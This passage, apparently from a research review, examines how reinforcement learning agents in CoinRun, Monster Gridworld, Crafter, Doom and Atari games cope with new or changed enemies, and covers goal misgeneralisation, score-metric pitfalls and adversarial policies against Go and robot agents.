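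Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the test levels. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still found goal misgeneralisation in agents trained on randomised grid worlds.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the agent seeks the coin in *CoinRun*. Over 50,000 test levels, a standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13%, while a simple program that only moves right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suspect the trained agent's small lead comes from avoiding monsters and lava, and from getting stuck less often.

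Armstrong and colleagues also show one level where the standard agent's behaviour looks very much like hesitation near an enemy. The agent stays stuck on the left, near some monsters, and never reaches the coin. The researchers describe it as too afraid to go near the monsters, and apologise for the anthropomorphism. They illustrate only this one level and give no count of how often the same thing happened, and the agent had met monsters throughout training.

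Their explanation for this level is that the agent learned the wrong goal. An agent trying to go right has to get past the monsters, whereas an agent trying to reach the coin can take it and finish the level before they arrive. Their proprietary method produced an agent that did this, and it collected the coin in 71.70% of all test levels. However, that agent kept learning on the changed levels, without rewards but with one hint from a human, so this wasn't a zero-shot test. If their explanation is right, an agent can stand still in front of an enemy because of the goal it has learned, without being uncertain about the enemy.

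An agent can still behave consistently when it meets an unfamiliar object. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. They scored each object separately for each agent, based on that agent's other choices. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. This suggests the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though training hadn't required them to have any.

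In these mazes, the preferences depended more on shape than on colour. The pattern was the opposite in a maze test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. None of these objects was an enemy, but the two results make it hard to predict whether an agent would respond to a zombie's colour or its outline.

### Monster Gridworld: when the threat goes away

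Shah and colleagues also built a game in which the danger fades during the episode. Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple is worth 1 point. The monsters chase the agent, which loses 1 point in a collision unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and one shield disappear. The agent can hold up to ten shields. At each turn, every remaining monster has a 20% chance of moving twice, so the agent can't always outrun them.

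Shields earn no points themselves, but the best strategy is to focus on them while monsters are around and on apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length and at least three billion steps per run. They dropped the best and the worst run for each length, then tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

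In the first 25 steps, some monsters are almost always still alive. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes therefore scores about equally well whether it has learned "collect shields" or "collect shields while there are monsters". Later in longer episodes, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields even then, and over the long episodes they gathered more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps had seen enough of the period without monsters to behave almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

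The short-episode agents failed only partially, since they still ate some apples and their behaviour fell somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and collecting only shields. This is the closest measured case of an agent protecting itself at the expense of its task, although it hoards shields instead of running away.

The argument reverses for an enemy that appears only at test time. Suppose someone trains an agent on the same grid with apples and shields but no monsters. "Collect apples" and "collect apples unless there are monsters" then earn identical rewards, so nothing favours the second. When five monsters appear in the test, the agent will most likely carry on collecting apples. This is a prediction, since Shah and colleagues don't report the experiment. Random weights on the unused monster input could also disturb the agent enough to make it hesitate.

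The reverse mistake, ignoring monsters that are still alive, would probably lose the agent more points. Hoarding shields after the danger has passed loses only the apples the agent could have eaten. If it ignores living monsters, it can lose a point at every collision, and a monster that hits it while it is unshielded stays in the game to hit it again. The agent would have some protection by luck, since it would walk over a few shields on its way to the apples.

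An agent trained without monsters would also have less information to go on, because it has no experience of them. The agents trained on 25 steps had at least eaten apples, and had never earned a point for a shield. Monster Gridworld may therefore understate how strongly old habits persist when the enemy is new.

Researchers would disagree about what to call this failure. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent has misgeneralised its goal if it competently collects apples while monsters reduce its score. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended behaviour, meaning that a little extra training would produce that behaviour much faster than training from scratch. An agent that has never needed to dodge anything may not meet that condition, in which case its failure would be a lack of capability. To settle the question, an experimenter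 would have to train the agent briefly with monsters present and measure how quickly it learns to dodge.

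## How much do agents lose in the survival game Crafter?

An agent can score lower because it hesitates near a threat, ignores it or flees from it. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game Crafter*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) measured how far scores fall when Crafter's enemies look different or there are more of them. Their 15 modified environments are called CrafterOOD. One group changes the colours of objects, including zombies, and the other changes the number of objects in the world. Every training environment contains zombies, so the agents always face a familiar enemy.

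These scores are out of date. Every agent in these tests trained for one million steps, and even in 2022, training the simplest agent for twenty million steps raised its score in the standard game from 10.3 to 29.1.

All six agents learned with PPO. The simplest, PPO-CNN, passes the image through a small network of filters. PPO-SPCNN keeps the image at full resolution throughout and has 134 million weights, compared with 1 million for PPO-CNN. LSTM-CNN and LSTM-SPCNN add a memory to these two networks. The last two agents are object-centric, which means they divide the image into pieces that should roughly match objects.

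### A score that can hide deaths

Hafner defined the Crafter score as

S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1,

where s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, and N is 22. Human experts scored 50.5 and an agent that acted at random scored 1.6. Stanić and colleagues print the formula without the final −1. If they also left it out of their calculations, all their scores are one point too high, but the drops between them are correct.

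Dying lowers this score only by preventing further achievements. Two of the 22 achievements are defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton, but none rewards survival itself. An agent that unlocks ten achievements in its first 500 steps and then dies scores the same as one that unlocks the same ten and survives to step 10,000.

The logarithm can also hide early deaths. Hafner chose it so that rare, difficult achievements would count for more than small improvements on easy ones. Raising a success rate from 0% to 1% doubles 1 + s_i, and so does raising it from 47% to 95%, so both changes add the same amount to the average. If a new enemy cut the share of episodes in which an agent collects wood from 95% to 47%, an increase from 0% to 1% in the share in which it finds a diamond would cancel out the loss.

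Even a very deadly enemy lowers the score by less than it lowers the success rates. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, was the best agent in Hafner's tests. If an enemy killed it at the start of half its episodes, all its success rates would halve, but the score calculated from them would fall by only about 39%. This is because halving the success rates of achievements it rarely or never unlocked barely changes the score.

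Stanić and colleagues don't report survival rates or success rates for individual achievements in the changed worlds. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports average return as well as the score, but return, like the score, is a poor measure of survival.

### Zombies in new colours

In the colour test, trees, cows, zombies, skeletons and stones each come in four colour variants. So does a sixth object, which the paper lists as coal in one place and iron in another. In the hardest version, agents train with only the original variant of each object and are tested with only the other three, in equal shares. The rules of the game stay the same, so only recognising objects becomes harder.

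The table gives each agent's scores in training and in the test, averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds. The first column shows what share of the training objects each of the three new variants makes up.

| Share of each new variant in training | PPO-CNN | LSTM-CNN | Object-centric self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 → 7.3 | 10.7 → 5.8 | 11.1 → 8.0 |
| 1% | 10.5 → 7.3 | 11.9 → 8.2 | 10.3 → 9.3 |
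| 2% | 10.9 → 8.6 | 11.4 → 9.1 | 10.5 → 9.9 |
| 4% | 10.1 → 9.1 | 11.5 → 10.1 | 10.5 → 9.4 |
| 8% | 9.9 → 9.2 | 10.7 → 10.4 | 9.8 → 9.2 |
| 16% | 9.9 → 10.0 | 11.5 → 11.4 | 9.6 → 10.6 |

With no exposure to the new colours, PPO-CNN lost 30% of its score, LSTM-CNN 46% and the self-attention agent 28%. Both agents with memory scored lower in the test than their counterparts without it, so memory did not help them adapt. Their training had never required them to work out what an unfamiliar object was, and unfamiliar images may also have disturbed what they stored in memory, though the paper doesn't test this.

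Stanić and colleagues write that agents in the hardest version rely on chance or on objects that look the same as before, such as water. Judging by their scores, the agents probably recognised more than that. Four achievements need no recoloured object: drinking, waking up, collecting a sapling and planting it. An agent that managed all four in every episode and nothing else would score 1.3. Adding a random agent's success rates on the other 18 brings this to about 2.0. PPO-CNN scored 7.3, so it must still have used many recoloured objects.

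It is unclear how much of the loss comes from zombies, because harmless objects changed colour too. An agent that can't recognise a tree gets no wood, which it needs to make a table or a tool. Under the score formula, going from defeating a zombie in every episode to never defeating one would by itself lower PPO-CNN's score by at most 2.2 points. The score fell by 3.2, so at least one point of the loss came from other achievements. Zombies could still have caused some of that loss by killing the agent before it could collect or build anything.

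### How a little exposure helps

The loss shrinks quickly once the new colours appear in training. LSTM-CNN loses 4.9 points with no exposure, 3.7 when each new variant makes up 1% of objects, 2.3 at 2%, 1.4 at 4%, 0.3 at 8% and 0.1 at 16%. The self-attention agent's loss falls from 3.1 points with no exposure to 1.0 at 1%, then changes less steadily.

PPO-CNN's results at 0% and 1% are identical to the last printed digit, including the variation between seeds, and PPO-SPCNN's are nearly identical. This may be a copying error, so the jump between 0% and 1% in the other agents is probably a better guide to the effect of the first 1% than PPO-CNN's apparent lack of gain.

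With three variants at 1% each, 3% of objects look new. A standard Crafter map has about 189 trees and 15 zombies. If the shares apply equally to each kind of object, a map contains five or six recoloured trees but, on average, fewer than 0.5 recoloured zombies at any one time. The agent therefore gets far more practice with recoloured trees than with recoloured zombies, and the recovery in its score could come mainly from trees. This makes the recovery weak evidence that a few sightings are enough to learn about an enemy.

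The test also lacks a proper retrained reference agent, meaning one of the same design trained with the change present. The closest substitute is an agent trained on all four variants in equal shares. In the world with only the three new variants, PPO-CNN trained this way scored 9.2 and LSTM-CNN scored 11.0. The versions that had never seen the new colours scored 1.9 and 5.2 points lower, respectively.

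### From three zombies to sixty

The other half of CrafterOOD keeps the original colours and changes the number of objects. The names of its versions describe how hard Stanić and colleagues meant them to be. These are the average numbers of each object in four of them:

| Version | Trees | Coal | Cows | Zombies | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (x4) | 764 | 206 | 100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Default | 189 | 50 | 26 | 15 | 9.5 |
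| Hard (x4) | 52 | 12.5 | 6 | 60 | 38 |
| Mix (x4) | 764 | 206 | 100 | 60 | 38 |

Agents lost the most when they trained in Easy (x4) and were tested in Hard (x4). PPO-CNN's score fell from 14.6 to 3.0, and the self-attention agent's fell from 17.8 to 4.9. PPO-CNN's 3.0 is not far above the 1.6 that random actions earn in the standard game.

PPO-CNN lost about four fifths of its score in a world with twenty times as many zombies, but the loss can't be attributed to the zombies alone. The new world also had about a fifteenth of the trees and a sixteenth of the coal and cows, so the agent would have struggled to find wood and food even if no zombie had come near it.

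Scores followed resources in tests with the Mix version, which has as many zombies and skeletons as Hard (x4) but as many resources as Easy (x4). When PPO-CNN trained in the default game and moved to Mix, its score rose from 10.2 to 11.2, despite four times as many enemies. All six agents scored at least slightly higher in Mix. When agents trained in Mix moved to the default game, they faced a quarter as many enemies, but every agent's score fell. PPO-CNN's dropped from 13.4 to 9.2.

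The extra resources in Mix may still hide harm from the extra enemies. PPO-CNN agents trained in the default game scored higher when moved to Mix, but 2.2 points below the 13.4 scored by agents trained there. Part of this gap could come from not having learned to handle crowds of zombies, and part from not having learned to exploit so many trees and cows. We also can't tell from the Crafter score whether the agents moved to Mix died sooner, since plentiful resources let an agent unlock achievements quickly before anything kills it.

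### Is the game harder, or just unfamiliar?

An agent's score can drop in a new world both because that world is harder for any agent and because this agent is unprepared for it. Comparing the agent with others trained in the new world separates the two effects. When PPO-CNN moved from Easy (x4) to the default game, its score fell 4.3 points, from 13.1 to 8.8. Agents trained in the default game scored about 10.3 there, so roughly 2.8 of the 4.3 points reflect a harder game and 1.5 reflect the agent's lack of preparation.

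In the same comparison, the self-attention agent's score fell from 18.6 to 12.8, a larger drop than PPO-CNN's. But 12.8 is still higher than the roughly 11 that the same design scored after training in the default game. Training with plentiful resources and few enemies had apparently taught it skills that remained useful in the default game, despite five times as many zombies. Looking only at the 5.8-point drop would give the false impression that the agent had failed to adapt.

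No agent was trained in either Hard version, so the most dramatic result can't be separated in this way. An agent trained in Hard (x4) might also score little more than 3.0 there because resources are so scarce, or it might score 10.

CrafterOOD already includes two worlds that would allow a much cleaner test. Easy (x4) and Mix have the same numbers of trees, coal and cows, and differ only in their enemies. An agent trained in Easy (x4) and tested in Mix would face 20 times as many zombies and about 15 times as many skeletons, and could be compared with agents trained in Mix. Stanić and colleagues report results for eight pairs of worlds, but not for this one.

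Their figures do cover agents trained with the extra enemies. PPO-CNN scored 13.1 and 14.6 in two sets of runs in Easy (x4) and 13.4 in Mix, so sixty zombies lowered its score little, if at all, when it could practise against them. The self-attention agent scored 18.6 and 17.8 in Easy (x4) but 15.5 in Mix, so the enemies seem to have lowered its score by two or three points even though it had trained against them. Even the cleaner test would not show how agents fare after training with no zombies, because training with three on the map gives them some experience of the enemy.

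### How the object-centric agents work

Stanić and colleagues designed the object-centric agents because they suspected that ordinary networks have trouble keeping information about separate objects apart. Their self-attention agent first runs the image through a stack of filters, then cuts the result into a grid of 64 patches and adds a code for each patch's position. A learned vector, the query q, determines which patches matter. The network turns each patch into a key k_i, used for comparison with the query, and a value v_i, which carries the information to pass on. Leaving out some details, the output is

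Σ w_i v_i, with w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The patches also exchange information with one another in the same way, and a final layer turns the output into action probabilities.

A new colour could interfere by lowering the comparison score of the patch with a zombie. As a made-up example, suppose that patch scores 3 and the other 63 patches score 0. The zombie's patch then has a weight of 0.24, about 20 times that of any other patch. If a new colour lowered its score to 0, its weight would fall to 1/64, or about 0.016, and it would have no more influence than any other patch.

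In one recorded fight, the agent gave a distant zombie little attention, then more as it came closer, and defeated it. Stanić and colleagues say their recordings are typical of most of a trained agent's episodes, but they don't measure how attention shifts when a zombie has an unfamiliar colour.

The second object-centric agent uses cross-attention, in which eight learned vectors, called slots, each gather information from the patches. The agent averages the slots before choosing an action. Its performance was sensitive to design changes. Adding layer normalisation, a standard component of such networks, cut its score in the standard game from 10.0 to 4.1, and letting it attend to single pixels instead of patches cut the score to 6.9. Everything in Crafter is the same size, which suits a fixed grid of patches. Stanić and colleagues suspect that attention over pixels would cope better with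 objects of different sizes, so the patch-based agents might do worse against an unusually large or small enemy.

### Is their advantage larger than chance?

Scores vary between training runs even when the agent's design and the world stay the same. In the hardest colour test, the self-attention agent averaged 8.0 across its ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.2. PPO-SPCNN averaged 7.7, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

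When each new colour made up 1% of training objects, the self-attention agent scored 9.3 and LSTM-SPCNN scored 8.6, a difference smaller than either agent's standard deviation. Stanić and colleagues compare the 9.3 with the 7.3 and 7.7 of the two PPO agents without memory, which makes the self-attention agent's lead look larger. At 2%, the self-attention agent scored 9.9 and LSTM-SPCNN scored 9.8. At 4%, the self-attention agent scored 9.4, below PPO-SPCNN's 10.2.

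Its advantage is more convincing in the number test. In Hard (x4) it scored 4.9 (standard deviation 0.6), while the best agent without an object-centric design scored 3.4 (standard deviation 0.4). It also kept 28% of its training score, compared with 21% for PPO-CNN. When agents moved from Easy (x4) to the default game, it scored 12.8, which was 3.0 points more than the best agent without an object-centric design. But it led by 0.3 points or less in three other pairs of worlds, and it trailed PPO-SPCNN by 2.3 points when agents moved from the default game to a version with twice the resources and half the enemies.

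Some of this advantage comes from playing better in general, because the self-attention agent already led in Easy (x4) during training. It used training settings that Stanić and colleagues had tuned for PPO-CNN, so tuning is unlikely to explain its lead over that agent.

Later work gives only indirect evidence that object-centric designs help against enemies. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) found that an object-centric method helped in complex simulated scenes where other methods tended to fail, but the robots learned by imitation and faced no enemies. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) points out that researchers often don't test such models for the out-of-distribution robustness they are supposed to provide.

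### Crafter tests since 2022

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes how Crafter's creatures behave. It also alters the rules for terrain, survival and crafting, but adds no new objects. The examples in *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) include aggressive cows, passive zombies, and skeletons that fight hand to hand instead of shooting arrows. Aggressive cows are a threat that a trained agent has learned to approach.

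For the main results of *Mars*, Tang and colleagues trained a new agent in each world for a million steps, so the scores measure how hard each world is to learn rather than how much a trained agent loses when it meets a new threat. DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, scored 14.2 in ordinary Crafter and 10.8 in a world with different survival rules. It scored 15.9 in a world with changes to both survival and crafting, so strange rules don't always make the game harder. PPO scored only 1.3 in ordinary Crafter, about the level of random actions, so we can learn little from its scores in the other worlds. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues put a DreamerV3 agent trained in ordinary Crafter into the changed worlds, which is closer to meeting a new threat after training.

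Several newer papers test generalisation without changing the enemies. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) trains agents on one map, then moves them to random ones. *PACE* (2026) tests agents on 20 held-out levels of Craftax and reports their average reward. In *CrafText Benchmark* (2025), agents follow written instructions, and their success roughly halves when the instructions combine objects in ways they did not see in training. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) still lists two of the CrafterOOD agents as baselines, but removes Crafter's survival requirements because they were too difficult for current agents.

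The zombie task of Dou and colleagues still comes closer to a truly new enemy than any of these tests.

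## What have tests in other games found?

The CrafterOOD tests changed how enemies looked and how many there were. Tests in other games have also changed how enemies behave and where they stand. Most of these changes are scripted, meaning a programmer chooses them in advance. In a harsher kind of test, researchers train an opponent to exploit the agent's weaknesses.

### Doom: six changes to the player

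Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, looked for a quick way to produce novelties, which are changes made to an environment after training without telling the agent. They described each game in a formal planning language, and a program generated about a hundred altered descriptions. A person then picked a promising one and programmed it into the real game. Finding, programming and testing one novelty took two to four hours.

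One of their games was a version of Doom with four enemies. The agent received a list of numbers describing itself, the enemies and the items, and chose among eight actions, such as stepping left, turning by 45 degrees and shooting. After 100 training games, it won 991 of 1,000 games in the unchanged world. It then played 1,000 games with each of six novelties.

| Change | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
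| Player loses 1 health point every 7 turns | 52.6% |
| Player loses an ammunition clip every 40 turns | 46.0% |
| Game turns the player by 90 degrees every 3 turns | 39.8% |
| Player loses 1 health point after changing position | 31.5% |
| Player loses 2 health points after rotating | 0.4% |
| Game turns the player another 15 degrees to the left after each rotation | 0.0% |

All six changes affect only how the player's own body or supplies work. The enemies' type and behaviour are the same as in training. The study shows that an agent can go from winning almost every fight to losing almost every fight, but it doesn't test a new enemy.

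Losing health or ammunition makes the game harder for any player, and Bercasio and colleagues didn't train an agent in the changed games for comparison. The last novelty is more informative because it doesn't take anything away from the player. If the extra 15 degrees follow every turn, a left turn becomes 60 degrees and a right turn becomes 30. A player who noticed this could face 12 directions instead of 8, so aiming should be no harder. The agent still won none of its 1,000 games, which suggests that it failed mainly because it didn't adjust.

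These six results are not typical of all possible changes, because Bercasio and colleagues were looking for changes with a large effect. They counted a change as useful only if it moved the win rate far enough, and could revise or discard one that didn't. Some changes help an agent. In Monopoly, making players lose $500 whenever they passed "Go" raised the trained agent's win rate by 4% to 5%.

### How HackAtari rewrites an Atari game

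Atari games are the most widely used test for reinforcement learning agents, but their source code is not public, so researchers can't rewrite the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the games through their working memory instead. An Atari game stores the position, colour and speed of its objects in numbered memory cells. HackAtari overwrites some of these cells during play, and the game continues from the new values.

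In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic. Cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Other changes are harder to work out. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

The first version of HackAtari had 50 changes across 16 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a later version with more than 200. They tested several kinds of agent, all trained on the original games, most for 200 million frames and some for 40 million. They also compared the agents with human players on 15 games.

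HackAtari edits a game's memory, so it can move, recolour, stop or remove what is already in the game, or bring in material from another level. It is therefore good for changing familiar enemies but poorly suited to creating new ones.

### The opponent that stops moving

Pong gives the clearest result for a change in an enemy's behaviour. The agent and a computer-controlled opponent each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. The final score is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. The standard opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height.

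In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it back. HackAtari does this by repeatedly resetting the opponent's paddle to its old position while the ball approaches the agent. The opponent can't affect the ball during that time, so returning it is no harder for the agent.

Even so, the average score of the PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Agents of the same design trained in the changed game scored 18.1, so the changed game was no harder to learn, and the drop came entirely from the first agents not having trained in it. Human players, who were already poor at Pong, scored slightly better against the lazy opponent than against the normal one.

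Delfosse and colleagues explain that agents learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Hiding the opponent leaves agents unable to return the ball properly. Their reliance on the opponent's paddle is hard to detect in the normal game. Maps of the image areas that most influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent is tracking the ball.

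The shortcut isn't inevitable. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that saw only the objects in each image, with the background removed. Two of these agents' scores fell from 18 and 19 points to 12, while the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15. All of the agents could see the opponent's paddle, but the two with the smaller drops evidently relied on it less.

### More enemies, still enemies and no enemies

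The next table shows eight changes to enemies or hazards that Blüml and colleagues tested. IMPALA is a training method that collects experience on many machines in parallel. The agents' scores are averages of the middle half of their episode scores, which limits the influence of unusual games. Human scores are calculated the same way for each player, then averaged across players.

| Game and change | What was new | PPO | IMPALA | Humans |
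|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist: two police cars chase constantly | Number and behaviour | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Pong: lazy enemy | Behaviour | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | Behaviour | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| StarGunner: "static flyers" | Behaviour | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 | Not tested |
| Boxing: fighters swap positions | Position | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 | Not tested |
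| Amidar: "pig enemies" | Apparently only the look | 1,052 → 1,313 | 1,215 → 1,122 | Not tested |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | Enemies missing | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | Enemies missing | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

The test in *Bank Heist* comes closest to the sudden arrival of a threat. The player drives through a maze and robs banks. Normally a police car appears after each robbery, but in the changed version police cars chase the player constantly. All five ordinary agents scored 0, as did four of the six agents that received information about objects instead of the usual image. The other two scored 61 and 108.

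A score of 0 means that in a typical episode the agent didn't complete a single robbery. Humans kept about 90% of their score, so the game was still playable, but that figure probably overstates how well they coped because the change also raised the reward for each robbery. Blüml and colleagues give no count of how the agents' episodes ended, so we can't tell whether the police caught the agents at once or the agents survived but never robbed a bank. The study also had no reference agent trained with the extra police.

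In *Boxing*, swapping the two fighters' positions doesn't change how the opponent looks or fights, but PPO still lost more than 40 points, and C51, a variant of the deep Q-network, fell from 77 to −16. Removing the background did not protect the two agents that had done well against the lazy Pong opponent, which fell even further, from 94 to −53 and from 96 to −65. It did protect them from a change of colour. When the agent's own boxer was turned red instead, they scored 80 and 96, while PPO fell to −1.

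A change in an enemy's behaviour can also raise one agent's score while lowering another's. In the shooting game StarGunner, the version called "static flyers" multiplied IMPALA's score by five and the deep Q-network's by four, presumably because enemies that don't move are easy targets, but PPO's score fell by 86%. Similarly, the "pig enemies" in Amidar raised PPO's score by a quarter but cut that of i-DQN, another variant of the deep Q-network, from 666 to 70.

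IMPALA was often more robust than the others, although it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that humans also played. Blüml and colleagues suspect that its training method helped. They also point to differences in network design, but they describe PPO's network in two incompatible ways, so we can't tell from their results whether the training method or the network design matters.

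### When an easier game breaks the agent

In Freeway, agents did worse after a change that made the game easier, so added difficulty can't explain the drop, as it might when an agent does worse against more police. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back, so stopping every car should make crossing trivial. Human scores doubled, but PPO fell from 31 crossings to about 8, and the deep Q-network, C51 and i-DQN all fell to 0.

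The agents may have learned to wait for a gap in the traffic. If so, an agent facing a parked car would wait until the game ends, because the car never moves. Blüml and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it's correct, the waiting is a clear case of hesitation in front of a harmless object.

The earlier HackAtari study is smaller, with agents trained for only 10 million frames, but it includes reference agents trained in the changed games.

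| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same PPO, changed game | PPO trained in changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Freeway: all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Boxing: agent can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
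| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

When all the cars in Freeway moved at the same speed, PPO lost 11.0 points. Agents trained with that traffic scored only 2.3 points below the original level, so PPO lost about 8.7 points because it hadn't trained with it. The one-armed boxer resembles the Doom novelties because the change affects the agent's own body, but here we know the game remained winnable, since an agent could learn to score 82.2 with one arm.

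In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent trained with PPO lost 80% of its score when the walls moved, even though the ghosts stayed the same. An agent that fails this badly in a new maze could fail after almost any change to the game. A large drop in score after an enemy changes is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a special problem with enemies, unless the same agent copes well with other changes.

The zeros for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are easy to misread. In Kangaroo, the goal is to reach a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen, but agents earn 4.5 times as many points by punching monkeys as by reaching the baby, so they learn to stay and fight. When the monkeys are removed, these agents score 0 because they have nothing to punch and never learned to climb to the top. Agents trained without monkeys also scored 0, because they reached the baby too rarely to learn from the reward.

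The same problem affects Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. With the enemies gone, the submarine earns points only by bringing up six divers at once, and PPO agents trained in this version failed to improve. These results show how much the original agents depended on enemies for points, but not that removing the enemies confused the agents.

### Was it a fair race against humans?

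Humans improved in 13 of the 15 games Blüml and colleagues tested, while most agents got worse. This supports the claim that the changes to the games are mostly simplifications. It is weaker evidence that humans adapt the first time they meet a change, because humans and agents took different tests.

The 128 people in the analysis all practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes and then played the changed version for another 15, so they had the most practice when they met the change. The consent form had told them that the study was about unknown changes in Atari games, so they knew to look for one. They could also learn from one attempt to the next while playing the changed version, whereas the agents' weights were frozen.

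The humans were also beginners. They lost heavily at Pong even before the game changed, so their scores could not fall much further, while the agents started close to the maximum score. A fairer comparison would count only each person's first attempt at the changed game and include people as skilled as the agents.

HackAtari could also be used to run the test missing from all of these results. In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo, while birds and other animals try to push the player into the water. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents in a version without these enemies, and the agents learned to collect the blocks. Putting such an agent into the normal game with its weights frozen would test it against enemies it had never seen. Delfosse and colleagues present the enemy-free version as a way to teach one skill at a time, and report no score for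 this test.

### An opponent trained to win

A programmer who scripts a change has to guess what will make the agent fail, but reinforcement learning can search for it. The experimenter freezes the trained agent, called the victim, and trains a second agent, called the adversary, to make it fail. The adversary's learned rule for choosing actions is called an adversarial policy.

This works because a frozen victim is just another part of the world as far as the adversary is concerned. Suppose the adversary takes action a, the victim takes action b, and the game moves from state s to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). If π_v is the victim's fixed policy, the adversary faces a world with the transition probabilities

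T_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

The adversary's task is an ordinary Markov decision process with one agent. The experimenter sets the adversary's reward to the negative of the victim's and trains the adversary with a standard method such as PPO. The adversary doesn't need to see the victim's weights, but it needs to play against the victim many times.

A trained adversary gives the closest practical estimate of an agent's worst case, though the true worst case may be worse because training can miss a weakness. The result is weak evidence of how the agent would do against an average enemy, since a game's ordinary zombies follow simple rules that nobody has tuned against that agent.

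*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020) made the method well known. According to *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022), Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against existing victims in simulated robot contests. The adversary couldn't tamper with the victim's inputs and could change what the victim observed only by moving its own body. The winning adversaries' movements looked random and uncoordinated, so they weren't simply better at the sport. Only the opponent's behaviour was new to the victim, since its type was familiar.

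Wang, Gleave and colleagues applied the idea to Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), using an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general. It won by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, and human experts could learn to do the same without a computer. KataGo had trained with the same board, stones and rules, so new behaviour by an opponent was enough to make it lose.

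In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend KataGo: training on hand-built examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

### A bystander that makes a robot freeze

In Go, the opponent's moves affect the victim's position on the board as well as what it observes. Lim and Soh designed a test in which the adversary could affect only what the victim observed. A simulated robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked about on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The human couldn't touch the robot, the cart or the boxes the robot needed.

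The robot received exact positions as numbers, so poor vision couldn't explain a failure. It earned 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for placing it on the cart, and lost 0.005 points per step. An episode ended when both boxes were on the cart or after 500 steps. A perfect run would score just under 6 points, and a robot that did nothing would score −2.5.

Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO, each alongside a human that chose its actions at random. They then froze the robots and trained three adversarial humans against each one. All five robots scored close to the maximum with the random human, but a robot's mean return fell by as much as 126% with an adversarial human. A drop of that size from about 5.5 leaves a mean return of roughly −1.4, so in many of those runs the robot can't have delivered even one box.

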